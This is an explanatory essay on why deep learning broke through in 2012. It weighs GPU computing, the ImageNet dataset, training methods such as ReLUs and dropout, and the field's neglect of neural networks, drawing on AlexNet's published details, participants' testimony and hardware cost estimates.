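# GPU computing, ImageNet and the timing of deep learning's success in 2012

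## What happened in 2012 and the competing explanations

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a program for recognising objects in photographs, at the University of Toronto. It is a neural network, which consists of many connected simple arithmetic units whose settings are learned from examples instead of chosen by a programmer. In 2012 it won the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), a yearly contest in image recognition, and a year later most of the entrants used networks of the same kind. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories had already trained such networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, and historians and computer scientists disagree about why computer vision took another 23 years to adopt them.

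ImageNet is a collection of about 15 million labelled photographs. The contest used a subset of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes and 150,000 other images for testing. Each photograph had a single label even if it showed several things. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. The organisers let a program offer five labels per image so that it would not be penalised for naming the apple. Top-5 error is the share of test images whose correct label is not among those five, and top-1 error is the share whose correct label is not the program's first choice.

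### How a convolutional network works and learns

A neuron in such a network takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The neurons form layers. The lowest layer takes in the pixels, each layer passes its output to the next, and the top layer gives a score for every class.

Networks that connect every neuron to every neuron in the layer below work badly for images. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, pointed out that even with a small image and a hundred neurons, the first layer alone would need tens of thousands of weights. Such a network would also have to learn to detect the same edge separately at every position. A convolutional network avoids both problems by applying the same small learned filters across the whole image. In their network, each filter covered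 a patch of five by five pixels, so it needed 25 weights plus one constant, however many positions it was applied to. A filter's outputs form a map of where a feature occurs. Pooling layers then shrink these maps by keeping the average or the maximum of neighbouring values, which makes a feature's exact position matter less. Later layers combine edges into motifs, motifs into parts and parts into objects.

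The weights in the filters start as random numbers and training adjusts them, so nobody designs the filters by hand. The network processes a small batch of labelled images, and a formula turns the gap between its scores and the correct labels into a single number, the error E. Backpropagation then computes how each weight affects E, working down from the output with the chain rule of calculus. If a weight w connects a neuron with output y to a neuron above it with summed input z, then ∂E/∂w = y × ∂E/∂z, and the backward pass has already computed ∂E/∂z. One pass therefore gives the derivative for every weight, while testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process with the next batch.

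A network with many weights can fit its training images closely and still fail on new ones. This is overfitting. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues gave a rule of thumb for the gap between test error and training error:

gap ≈ k × (h/P)^α

Here P is the number of training examples, h measures the model's capacity, k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. A bigger network needs more examples to keep the gap small, which is one reason it is hard to discuss computing power and data separately.

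Three training techniques recur in explanations of deep learning's success in 2012. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is a neuron that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Older networks used S-shaped functions that flatten out at both ends, where the gradient is nearly zero and the network learns very slowly. Dropout reduces overfitting by switching off neurons at random during training, so that no neuron can rely on particular others. Data augmentation also reduces overfitting, by adding altered copies of the training images to the training set.

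### AlexNet and its result

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2012 paper that they reprinted in 2017 with a new prologue and epilogue. The network has eight learned layers, five convolutional followed by three fully connected, with 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters (the adjustable weights and constants). It takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels as input.

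Training went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times and took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards. These were graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for video games, which do many simple calculations at once. Each card had three gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half the filters on each card and let the two exchange data only at certain layers.

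Even with so many images, overfitting was a serious problem. "It overfits a lot", Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) wrote on their contest slides, which had the same title as the paper. To reduce overfitting, they trained on patches cut at random from slightly larger images and on mirror images of those patches, which by their count multiplied the training set by 2,048. They also shifted the colours. They applied dropout to two of the fully connected layers, switching off each neuron with probability one half, which roughly doubled the number of training steps needed. All the layers but the last used ReLUs, which made training several times faster than older activation functions did.

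The winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. A single AlexNet reached 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five similar networks lowered the error to 16.4%. The team reached 15.3% by adding two more networks, for a total of seven, that it had first trained on the whole of ImageNet, about 15 million images. The organisers list 16.4% as the score on contest data alone, which makes it the fairer figure for comparing methods. On either figure, the lead was about twice as large as the winner's lead in 2010 or 2011.

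The runner-up and most of the other leading entrants in 2012 used some form of the Fisher vector pipeline, which feeds hand-designed image features to a simple classifier. Entries using hand-designed features had won with errors of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, so the established approach was still improving, but slowly. Convolutional networks then reduced the winning error to 2.25% by 2017. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the organisers retired the classification contest that year.

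### How little the design had changed

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, had already combined the main parts of a convolutional network: filters that repeat across the image, layers that average and shrink the resulting maps, and backpropagation to set the weights. They trained it on 9,840 digits, most of them from handwritten postcodes on American mail, and it got 3.4% of the test digits wrong. LeNet-5, from 1998, was a larger network of the same kind, and was used commercially to read several million bank cheques a day.

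| | 1989 network | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 16 × 16, grey | 32 × 32, grey | 224 × 224, colour |
| Learned layers | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Connections | 98,442 | 345,308 | 630 million |
| Free parameters | 2,578 | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* calls AlexNet "simply far larger" than LeCun's networks, which is nearly right. AlexNet had about a thousand times as many parameters as LeCun's 1998 network, LeNet-5, but was hardly deeper. It also used ReLUs instead of an S-shaped activation function, max pooling instead of average pooling, and dropout, which LeNet-5 lacked. Part of the dispute is whether those changes were details or preconditions for AlexNet's success.

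The 1989 network took about three days to make 30 passes through its digits on a Sun workstation. AlexNet took less than twice as long, even though its training involved more than two million times as much work, measured crudely as connections times images times passes. Researchers in both years seem to have built about as large a network as they could train in under a week.

### The explanations on offer

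The most common explanation is computing power. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls hardware a "missing ingredient" and adds that the computation neural networks required was a main reason researchers in the 1990s and early 2000s preferred simpler methods that were easier to optimize. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues more forcefully that most of the algorithmic parts had existed for decades but were badly suited to ordinary processors, and became practical only through a "hardware fluke", the chip developed for video games. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) adds that even if the data had been available earlier, the lack of computing power would still have held neural networks back.

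Another possible explanation is the availability of labelled data. Understanding AI argues that even with a big enough supercomputer in the early 1990s, LeCun would not have had the images to train a network of AlexNet's size. There is some evidence for this from just before the 2012 contest. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a Computer History Museum essay, recalls that DanNet, a convolutional network that a Swiss laboratory trained on GPUs, won four image-recognition contests in 2011. Those contests used smaller datasets, and according to the essay, the victories had little effect on the field. They show that a GPU and a convolutional network were not enough to persuade computer vision researchers to adopt the approach, but not whether the missing element was the quantity of training data or the prestige of the benchmark.

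Other accounts give more of the credit to training methods. In a review of the field, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) attributed AlexNet's success to the efficient use of GPUs, ReLUs, dropout and deformed copies of the training images. The last three are techniques that someone could in principle have thought of much earlier. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) calls the explanation based on compute and data the "reductive answer" because it leaves out the many other innovations behind the breakthrough.

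The last explanation is that the field neglected convolutional networks. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton also wrote that most researchers in machine learning and computer vision had "largely forsaken" them. Many believed that training would get stuck in poor local minima, settings of the weights that no small change could improve, but this turned out to be rarely a problem with large networks. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) describes how such preferences sustain themselves. A community committed to one type of model chooses problems that suit it, builds tools for it and judges rivals by its standards. On this view, convolutional networks could have succeeded earlier if more people had worked on them. One objection is that people left because the results were poor. Understanding AI reports that attempts to extend the networks of the 1990s to larger and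 more complex images "didn't go well". If so, the neglect was partly a result of whatever else was missing.

A binding constraint is the missing ingredient that would have brought success if it had been added with nothing else changed. If both counterfactuals above are right, neither computing power nor data was the binding constraint by itself in the 1990s, because supplying one would still have left the other lacking. An overhang is a stock of usable resources, such as computing power, that has grown beyond what current methods exploit and allows a sudden gain once methods do exploit it. If 2012 was the release of an overhang, then chips and images had been sufficient for some time before anyone used them properly.

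The convergence of chips, data and methods explains little about the timing of 2012, because a similar convergence had been described before. In 1998, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues credited the progress of the preceding decade to cheap machines with fast arithmetic, large databases and powerful learning techniques. The amounts available then were enough for recognizing digits. An explanation of the timing has to show how much of each a harder task required, and when that much became available.

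### Two questions, and the evidence for each

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the question of why AlexNet beat its rivals in 2012 with that of why nobody did the same in 2002.

In 2012 every team had the same 1.2 million training images, and AlexNet won even without its extra data. GPUs were on general sale, and a University of Amsterdam team had used one to train its classifier for the contest's object-localisation task in 2011. Access to data or chips therefore cannot explain why one team finished so far ahead. The methods differed in how much they could gain from data and chips. Dotan and Milli illustrate this with two curves, in which one type of model does better when data is scarce and the other overtakes it when data is plentiful. They place neural networks in the second group for both data and computing power.

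Convolutional networks already existed in 2002, so being the better method does not explain why they succeeded in 2012 rather than a decade earlier. In 2002 there was no ImageNet, and few people in computer vision were trying convolutional networks. Nvidia's CUDA system, which made its GPUs easy to program for purposes other than graphics, was still five years away, and dropout was a decade away. With so much missing at once, the historical record alone cannot show which absence mattered most.

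Some of the available evidence explains AlexNet's victory better than its timing, and some does the reverse. Participants can report what they tried and believed, but they can't know from experience what would have happened if ImageNet had existed in 2002, and several have a stake in the answer. Records of chip speeds, prices and dataset sizes can show when a run like AlexNet's became affordable, and any delay after that date needs another cause. An ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component to see how much the result depends on it, can measure what ReLUs or dropout contributed to the 2012 system. Because it uses the 2012 data and hardware, it explains the victory better than the timing. Reruns of old experiments with later methods come closest to testing the 2002 counterfactual, because they keep the old data and change only the techniques. Charts of training compute over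 the decades can show whether 2012 broke with the earlier trend, but they can't show by themselves whether more computing power caused the success or resulted from it.

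## What the people involved say caused it

The people who built AlexNet, and others who worked on neural networks before it, mostly credit data and computing power. They disagree about which mattered more, and Hinton has given different answers at different times. Several also blame the field for giving up on neural networks too early. Most of them gave these explanations after deep learning had already succeeded.

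### What AlexNet's authors wrote in 2012 and 2017

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, published in 2012, is the account least influenced by hindsight. It says that convolutional networks had been "prohibitively expensive" to apply to high-resolution images on a large scale until GPUs with highly optimised code became powerful enough. GPU memory and the training time the researchers were willing to accept were the main limits on the size of their own network. All their experiments suggested that they could improve their results just by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

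That was a forecast, and error rates did fall by a further factor of three by 2015. In an epilogue to the 2017 reprint, however, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton attributed the improvement to better hardware, more layers and "a host of technical advances", so it was not simply a matter of waiting. Hinton was less careful in an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine. He said that neural networks get better automatically with more data and a faster computer, without anyone writing more code.

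In the 2012 paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also gave methods a good deal of credit. They listed the unusual features of their design in their estimated order of importance, with ReLUs first, ahead of the use of two GPUs. They wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older kind of neuron. They were not quite consistent about data. The introduction describes ImageNet as large enough to train such networks "without severe overfitting", but they later reported substantial overfitting without dropout, and said that without data augmentation they would have had to use much smaller networks. By their own account, 1.2 million images were enough only with those two techniques.

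By 2017 the explanation had become simpler. The new prologue says that networks with many layers proved very difficult to train in the 1980s, and that many researchers wrongly concluded that learning from random initial weights was too hard. It says the networks had really needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". The epilogue gives much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks, but says that Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, and her colleagues supplied the "essential missing ingredient". Neither passage mentions ReLUs or dropout.

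The winners gave up little by crediting somebody else's dataset, because if data and computing power were all that was missing, the approach Hinton had defended since the 1980s had been right all along. Their statement therefore deserves less of the extra weight usually given to statements that go against the speaker's interest.

Sutskever has since divided the history differently, calling the years from about 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). This describes what followed AlexNet, but it fits poorly with the idea that progress from 2012 on depended mostly on size.

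### How Hinton changed his mind

Hinton used to see the need for labels as a defect of backpropagation. Almost all data is unlabelled, so he looked for methods that could learn from it. His main remedy was unsupervised pre-training, in which the network first learns to model the images, one layer at a time, and backpropagation then makes only small adjustments using the few labels available.

The abstract of an undated talk by Hinton, *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, apparently from before AlexNet, describes two systems that learned about 100 million parameters in "a few GPU days". Krizhevsky and two other researchers developed them, using image collections with far fewer than a million labelled examples. AlexNet had fewer parameters and took longer to train. This comparison overstates the earlier hardware's power, because one of the collections consisted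 of very small pictures, and AlexNet applied each filter at many positions in a much larger image. Even so, the group seems to have felt the lack of labels more than the lack of computing power.

AlexNet used no pre-training. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the paper that introduced it, says pre-training was left out to keep the experiments simple but was still expected to help, especially if computing power grew faster than the supply of labels. So even in 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had not concluded that enough labelled data would make pre-training unnecessary.

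Hinton's slides for a talk in January 2015, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, contain both the old diagnosis and the new one. An early slide faults backpropagation for requiring labelled data, for being very slow in networks with several hidden layers and for getting stuck in poor local optima. A later one admits that "we all drew the wrong conclusions" about why it had failed in 1986, and lists what Hinton now considered the real reasons:

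1. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers chose the initial weights in a "stupid" way.
4. They used the wrong type of non-linearity, meaning the S-shaped function that ReLUs later replaced.

The first two figures are roughly right if AlexNet is the standard. Hinton's best-known demonstration from 1986, a network that learned family relationships, had 104 training examples, and the ImageNet contest had more than 11,000 times as many. The contest had only somewhat more than a hundred times as many images as LeCun's 1989 digit dataset, but training AlexNet took millions of times as much computation as training LeCun's network. These ratios only show how far the 1980s fell short of AlexNet, though. A less impressive success might still have won people over with a much smaller dataset and a much slower machine.

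Nobody needed a faster chip to choose better initial weights or a different function, so the last two reasons, half of Hinton's list, support the view that better training methods were missing. But the list is about backpropagation in general. According to the same slides, people in machine learning gave up on the method because it did not seem to make good use of many hidden layers, except in convolutional networks and one other type. LeCun's convolutional networks read handwriting well with neurons that used an S-shaped function. The problems with deep networks in general may therefore not explain why convolutional networks failed to recognise photographs.

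In his lecture for the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, Hinton said that the "deciding factor" was the increase in computing power (*Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*). He immediately added that much of the credit belonged to people who collected big databases, like Li, and people who made computers fast, like the chip designer David Patterson. In February 2026 he told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell that in the 1980s "we needed more data and more compute", and that nobody had realised this was the main problem. He put better neurons and better protection against overfitting among the "other little problems".

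This ranking goes against his own interest, because he said in the same interview that ReLUs and dropout were among the ideas he contributed to AlexNet. He estimated that dropout "helped about one percent". Over nine years, however, he had named the dataset as the essential ingredient (with his co-authors), then computing power as the deciding factor, and then both. He has consistently put scale ahead of technique since 2017, but his testimony can't establish whether data or computing power mattered more.

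Hinton's memory for dates is also a problem. In the Turing lecture, he listed ReLUs and dropout among advances that researchers made between 2005 and 2009, but the AlexNet paper cites work from 2010 for ReLUs and from 2012 for dropout, which it calls "recently introduced". If both techniques had been ready by 2009, deep learning would still have needed a dataset and a fast enough chip, but if dropout dates from 2012, it may itself have been the last thing needed.

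Retelling can also move credit from one person to another. Hinton told Mitchell, who interviewed him for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's podcast series *Machine Learning*, that a former student pointed out to him in about 2006 that GPUs suited neural networks. The series advertises the episode as covering Hinton's "early realization" of this. In 2009 he told an audience of a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's GPUs because they made programs run about thirty times as fast. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, and the company declined. Hinton says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, realised only in 2012 that the cards were supercomputers for machine learning.

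### Whether an ingredient was needed or was the last to arrive

Many of these statements are about what AlexNet needed. That is easy to establish but doesn't explain much about timing, since AlexNet also needed digital cameras and the internet. An ingredient explains the date only if it arrived shortly before 2012, or if something kept people from using it until then.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who has also rerun LeCun's 1989 network with later methods, gives the longest list of what was needed. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, he wrote that LeCun in 1989 would have found AlexNet's architecture and training algorithm "extremely recognizable". He was inclined to credit the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and the people who developed GPUs and wrote CUDA. His list also included the people who built Google Image Search, which supplied the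 first guesses at ImageNet's labels, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace for small online tasks where the project had those labels checked. He described Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton as doing the "final assembly".

Karpathy's account improves on the simpler ones by treating the dataset as partly a product of the same computing industry that made the chips. He also asked what could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years, and found it hard to name any one thing. That answer is reasonable for 2002, but less so for the last few years before 2012, because image search, Mechanical Turk and CUDA all existed by 2007.

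A recollection from the supercomputer industry has the same limits. In an interview for Web of Stories, one of the people behind Thinking Machines, a company that built highly parallel computers in the 1980s, said that people used its machine for neural networks but that it was "thousands of times too slow to really make it work". Manufacturers rarely say that of their own product, which makes the remark more believable, but the speaker softened it by adding that later systems use the same basic architecture. The remark is good evidence that the 1980s were too early, but it doesn't show whether 2005 would also have been too early.

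In September 2024, Understanding AI reports, Li said that 2012 was symbolic because "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time": neural networks, big data in the form of ImageNet, and GPU computing. But all three existed by 2009, when her team published ImageNet and Hinton was recommending GPUs to his colleagues. In her memoir, which Understanding AI quotes, Li describes how the contests of 2010 and 2011 brought only small gains, and she began to wonder whether ImageNet was too much for most algorithms and whether her bet on data had failed. She had staked more on data than anyone else, and her doubts in 2011 show that data alone was not producing the breakthrough.

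Hinton told Mitchell some of what happened in those three years. When ImageNet appeared, LeCun saw that convolutional networks could win the contest and tried to get the students and postdocs in his lab to enter, but they all declined. In Toronto, Sutskever saw the opportunity and pressed for Krizhevsky to take it up, though there was some reluctance there too. Hinton bought two GPUs for Krizhevsky, who kept them in his bedroom and wrote code for them that Hinton believes was much better than anyone else's.

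This is one man's recollection more than a decade later, and part of it concerns another laboratory. If it is accurate, some of the final delay depended on who was willing to try and who could program the chips well. That part of the delay may have been short, because GPUs were also getting faster during those years and a team that entered in 2010 would not have had dropout.

### The neglect explanation

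LeCun most clearly expresses the view that the field held itself back. He told Communications of the ACM that he was surprised by "how late the deep learning revolution was" and by how fast it went once it started. He would have expected more gradual progress, but people "abandoned the whole idea of neural nets" between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, despite evidence that they worked. He, Bengio and Hinton made the same complaint in their 2015 review. The explanation is convenient for LeCun, who developed convolutional networks in the 1980s, because it doesn't blame his method for the delay.

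Li, who was not part of the neural network camp, provides better support. She was incredulous when she learned that a neural network had won her contest. "Most of us saw the neural network as a dusty artifact encased in glass", she wrote in her memoir, quoted in Understanding AI. There is little reason to doubt her, since she was admitting a mistake she had shared. She also said that before ImageNet, people "did not believe in data". Researchers who doubted both neural networks and large datasets were unlikely to combine them.

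Hinton gave examples of this in his Turing lecture. A leading machine learning conference turned down one of his papers, and a friend on the committee explained that it had already accepted another paper on deep learning. At a different conference, in about 2009, a reviewer told Bengio that neural network papers had no place there. Hinton was angriest about the rejection of a paper by LeCun and his co-workers on dividing an image into labelled regions. The main computer vision conference rejected it even though it beat the best existing results. One reviewer objected that the paper contained nothing about computer vision because the system learned everything. The same story appears in the prologue to the AlexNet paper, written about four years after the rejection, which puts the rejection around 2012. The necessary chips and images existed by then, so at least in that case the obstacle was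 attitude.

These complaints come from rejected authors, and the reviewers' side is missing. The attitude they describe also changed quickly. Hinton told Mitchell that Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman, two of his most vigorous opponents in computer vision, looked at AlexNet's results and conceded that he had been right. About a year later Zisserman's group was building better networks than Toronto's. People who change their minds that quickly would probably have done so in 2002 too, if anyone had shown them a comparable result. But neglect could have reduced the number of people trying to produce such a result.

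It is harder to say whether leaving the field was a mistake at the time. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that researchers need a "top-down belief" to sustain them when experiments contradict them, because a failure may come from a bug rather than a wrong idea, and researchers can't tell which from the data. In the 1990s, a neural network that did badly on photographs might have been too small, short of examples or badly initialised, or the whole approach might have been hopeless, and the error rate would have looked much the same. Even Hinton lost faith in backpropagation for a while. He told Mitchell that in the 1980s he withdrew as an author of the books that made it famous, because he had decided it was "a silly idea" and that another kind of network, the Boltzmann machine, was the future. People who held stubbornly to ideas that failed are seldom asked to explain 2012,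 so most of the surviving testimony comes from people who were stubborn about ideas that worked.

Neural networks succeeded in speech recognition before they did in vision. In 2009 Hinton's students trained one on GPUs to identify the basic sounds in recorded speech. It got 23.0% of them wrong, against 24.4% for the best earlier system, according to the *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* slides. IBM, Microsoft and Google then adopted the approach, and Hinton told Mitchell that by 2010 it was clear that neural networks were the right way to identify these sounds. He says success came earlier in speech because speech, unlike vision, had millions of examples, thanks to a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. He also thinks speech is an easier problem.

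If prejudice against neural networks was the main obstacle, it is not obvious why speech researchers dropped it three years before vision researchers did. The comparison favours data as the explanation, but only moderately. Hinton called the database for the 2009 speech experiment "little" in his Turing lecture, and the network in that experiment relied on pre-training, which AlexNet did not use.

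The neglect explanation also tends to make heroes of the few who persisted, and who counts as a hero can depend on the audience. When Hinton presented a new Toronto research centre and its plans for paying professors and students, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, one of his slides was titled "How research in Canada precipitated the AI revolution". Gary Marcus, in *Deep Learning* (2018), pointed out that other laboratories were already doing similar work in 2012, and cited a paper from that year by Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland. That group's DanNet had already won contests in 2011. At least two groups got strong results from convolutional networks on GPUs within about a year of each other, so a breakthrough of some kind would probably have come soon even if Krizhevsky had never entered the contest.

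## The hardware record: when enough computing power became affordable

Hinton's estimate that the computers of the 1980s were "millions of times too slow" does not establish when computers became fast enough. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published enough detail about AlexNet to work out how much computation its training took. Measurements of older machines show who could have done that much computation earlier, and at what price.

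### How much computation AlexNet needed

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them a machine does per second. The AI company OpenAI used two methods to estimate AlexNet's training compute, the total number of FLOP performed to train it.

One way is to count the operations. AlexNet does about 0.75 billion multiply-add steps to classify an image, and each step is two FLOP. Training on an image takes about three times as much work as classifying it, because of the backward pass. For 90 passes through 1.2 million images, this gives:

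1.2 × 10^6 × 90 × 0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

The other way starts from the hardware. The two GTX 580 cards each had a top speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s and ran for about five and a half days, or 475,000 seconds. Real programs fall well short of a chip's top speed, so OpenAI assumed that the cards averaged 33% of it:

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 475,000 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

The 33% is a rule of thumb, and OpenAI warns that the second method can easily be off by a factor of two. The two methods give nearly the same result here, so the rule of thumb was about right. AlexNet's training took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, and the two cards together sustained about 1 trillion FLOP/s for most of a week.

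The figure of 5 × 10^17 FLOP is for one network. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven, and the team must also have made many trial runs that it did not publish. But a single AlexNet would still have won easily, so the figure is a fair estimate of the computation that one winning network required. The second card was not essential for speed. OpenAI's list includes another convolutional network that took almost the same amount of computation, and its creators trained it on one GTX 580 in 12 days.

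### The machine that could have done it in 1997

In 1989, LeCun's group trained a slightly smaller version of the 1989 network described earlier on a Sun-4/260 workstation. Karpathy reports that the network processed 167,693 images over three days of training, with about 64,000 multiply-adds for each image. By OpenAI's counting method, that is about 6 × 10^10 FLOP, or an average of about 250,000 FLOP/s. At that speed, the Sun would have taken about 60,000 years to train AlexNet.

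Eight years later, one machine, ASCI Red, was fast enough. Intel built it for Sandia National Laboratories, which wanted to simulate how ageing nuclear weapons behave without testing them. It had 9,072 Pentium Pro processors and a top speed of 1.8 trillion FLOP/s, according to Sandia's *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*. Linpack, the standard supercomputer benchmark, measures how fast a machine solves a large system of linear equations. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* gives ASCI Red's Linpack speed as 1.07 trillion FLOP/s in June 1997, and TOP500's *ASCI Red* lists 1.34 trillion that November.

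At the June speed, ASCI Red would have completed AlexNet's training in a little over five days, about as long as Krizhevsky's two cards took. That estimate is optimistic because such a machine runs Linpack more efficiently than it would have run the training. Training changes the weights after every small batch of images, so thousands of processors would have had to exchange results constantly. OpenAI assumes that ordinary processors average 17% of their top speed in training, and at that rate ASCI Red would have needed 18 days. Even the Hitachi computer that held the speed record before ASCI Red, at 0.37 trillion FLOP/s, could in principle have done the work in about two weeks.

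The obstacle was price. In 1995 Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* put the agreement between Sandia and Intel at $46 million, and Sandia later gave the cost as $55 million. *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, put the price of a high-end graphics card at $200 to $500 in 2005. If Krizhevsky's two cards cost about the same, they cost $1,000 at most together, and the price of a trillion FLOP/s had fallen by a factor of around 50,000 in 15 years, not counting the computer that held the cards.

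A single experiment would have needed only a few days of the supercomputer's time. ASCI Red stayed in service for eight years, so its purchase price works out at about $19,000 a day, and a five-day run would have cost roughly $100,000 before electricity and staff. A large research grant could have covered one such run. Sandia also ran some unclassified problems on the machine, including a simulation of a comet hitting the ocean that used 1,500 of its processors for two days. The computing power was therefore not completely out of reach for civilian science in 1997, but someone would have had to persuade a weapons laboratory to spend a week of the world's fastest computer's time on recognising objects in photographs. The case would have been weak, since ImageNet did not yet exist and there was no reason to expect the first attempt to work.

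### Why graphics chips suited neural networks

A graphics chip, or GPU, calculates the colour of every pixel on a screen many times a second, and it can work on each pixel without waiting for the others. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) explain in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* how this shaped the hardware. An ordinary processor, or CPU, is designed to finish a single task quickly, and it uses much of its area to predict what the program will do next and reorder instructions, which leaves room for only a few cores. A GPU has many simple arithmetic units instead. When one group of calculations has to wait for data from memory, the chip switches to another group. Nvidia's GTX 280, the card used in several of the studies below, had 240 such units and could read its memory more than four times as fast as an Intel CPU of the same period could read its own.

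The work in a neural network divides up in the same way. The neurons in a layer do not depend on one another, so the chip can compute them in parallel. Computing a whole layer for a batch of images amounts to multiplying two large matrices. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 multiplications but involves only about n^2 numbers, so the chip can use each number many times after fetching it, which keeps the arithmetic units busy.

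Convolutional layers look less regular because they slide small filters over an image. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard got around this in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006) by "unrolling" the convolution, which turns the layer's work into a matrix product in both the forward and backward passes.

Steinkraus and his co-authors, then at Microsoft Research and Stanford, considered several other learning methods for the GPU, including decision trees and support vector machines, the type of classifier that won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011. They rejected these methods for needing to access memory too often. This supports the argument of "The Hardware Lottery" that a chip designed for games happened to favour one approach over its rivals. However, other researchers had support vector machines running on GPUs by 2008, so the advantage was not absolute.

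### What CUDA changed

In 2005, programmers who wanted to use a graphics card for other kinds of computing had to express their calculations as drawing operations. Steinkraus and his co-authors had the card draw triangles, while a small program called a pixel shader set the "colour" of each pixel, which was a number in their neural network. Pixels could not exchange results, so adding up a neuron's inputs took several rounds of drawing. A simple two-layer network required about twenty shaders. Low precision was also a problem on one of their two cards, made by ATI, which calculated with 24-bit numbers. Networks trained on it made about twice as many errors as networks trained on a CPU.

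Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006 and released the first version in 2007. It let people program the company's cards in a language similar to C. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) describes how the programmer divides a calculation into blocks, and each block into many threads that run side by side. The threads in a block share a small, very fast memory and can wait for one another, so adding up a neuron's inputs no longer takes a series of drawing passes. The main remaining difficulty was the slow copying of data between the computer's memory and the card, so Raina and colleagues kept all of the network's weights on the card throughout training and sent the training examples over in large chunks.

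From 2007, CUDA made it fairly easy to train a neural network on a graphics card, but demand was weak at first. Understanding AI reports that CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. By 2012, most machine learning researchers had still not tried training a network this way.

### How much faster GPUs really were

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, reported an early success. They made a text-detection system about 20 times as fast with an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, by collecting many inputs so that the card could process them as one large matrix. The best-known later figures come from the Swiss group behind DanNet. It published Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, on fully connected networks, and a year later Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional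 Neural Networks for Image Classification*. A speedup means little without knowing what the GPU was competing against, and the comparisons varied a great deal:

| Study | GPU | Compared with | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | GeForce 6800 Ultra | Ordinary code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4 | up to 3.3 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | Programmed with pixel shaders | CPU code without unrolling | 3.1 to 4.1 |
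| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | GTX 280 | Fast maths library on a dual-core CPU | 13 to 73 |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | GTX 280 | "Standard microprocessors" | 40 |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011 | GTX 480 and 580 | Compiler-optimised CPU code | 10 to 60 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2010 | GTX 280 | Hand-tuned code on a quad-core Core i7 | 2.5 on average |

Before CUDA, better software on an ordinary processor gave most of the speedup that a graphics card did. Intel's maths library made the 2005 network 2.2 times as fast on the same Pentium, so the graphics card was about 1.5 times as fast as the Pentium using the library. For smaller networks, the Pentium with the library was faster than the card. In 2006, unrolling the convolutions and using a good matrix library made the CPU version 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast, so the GPU version was only about a third faster.

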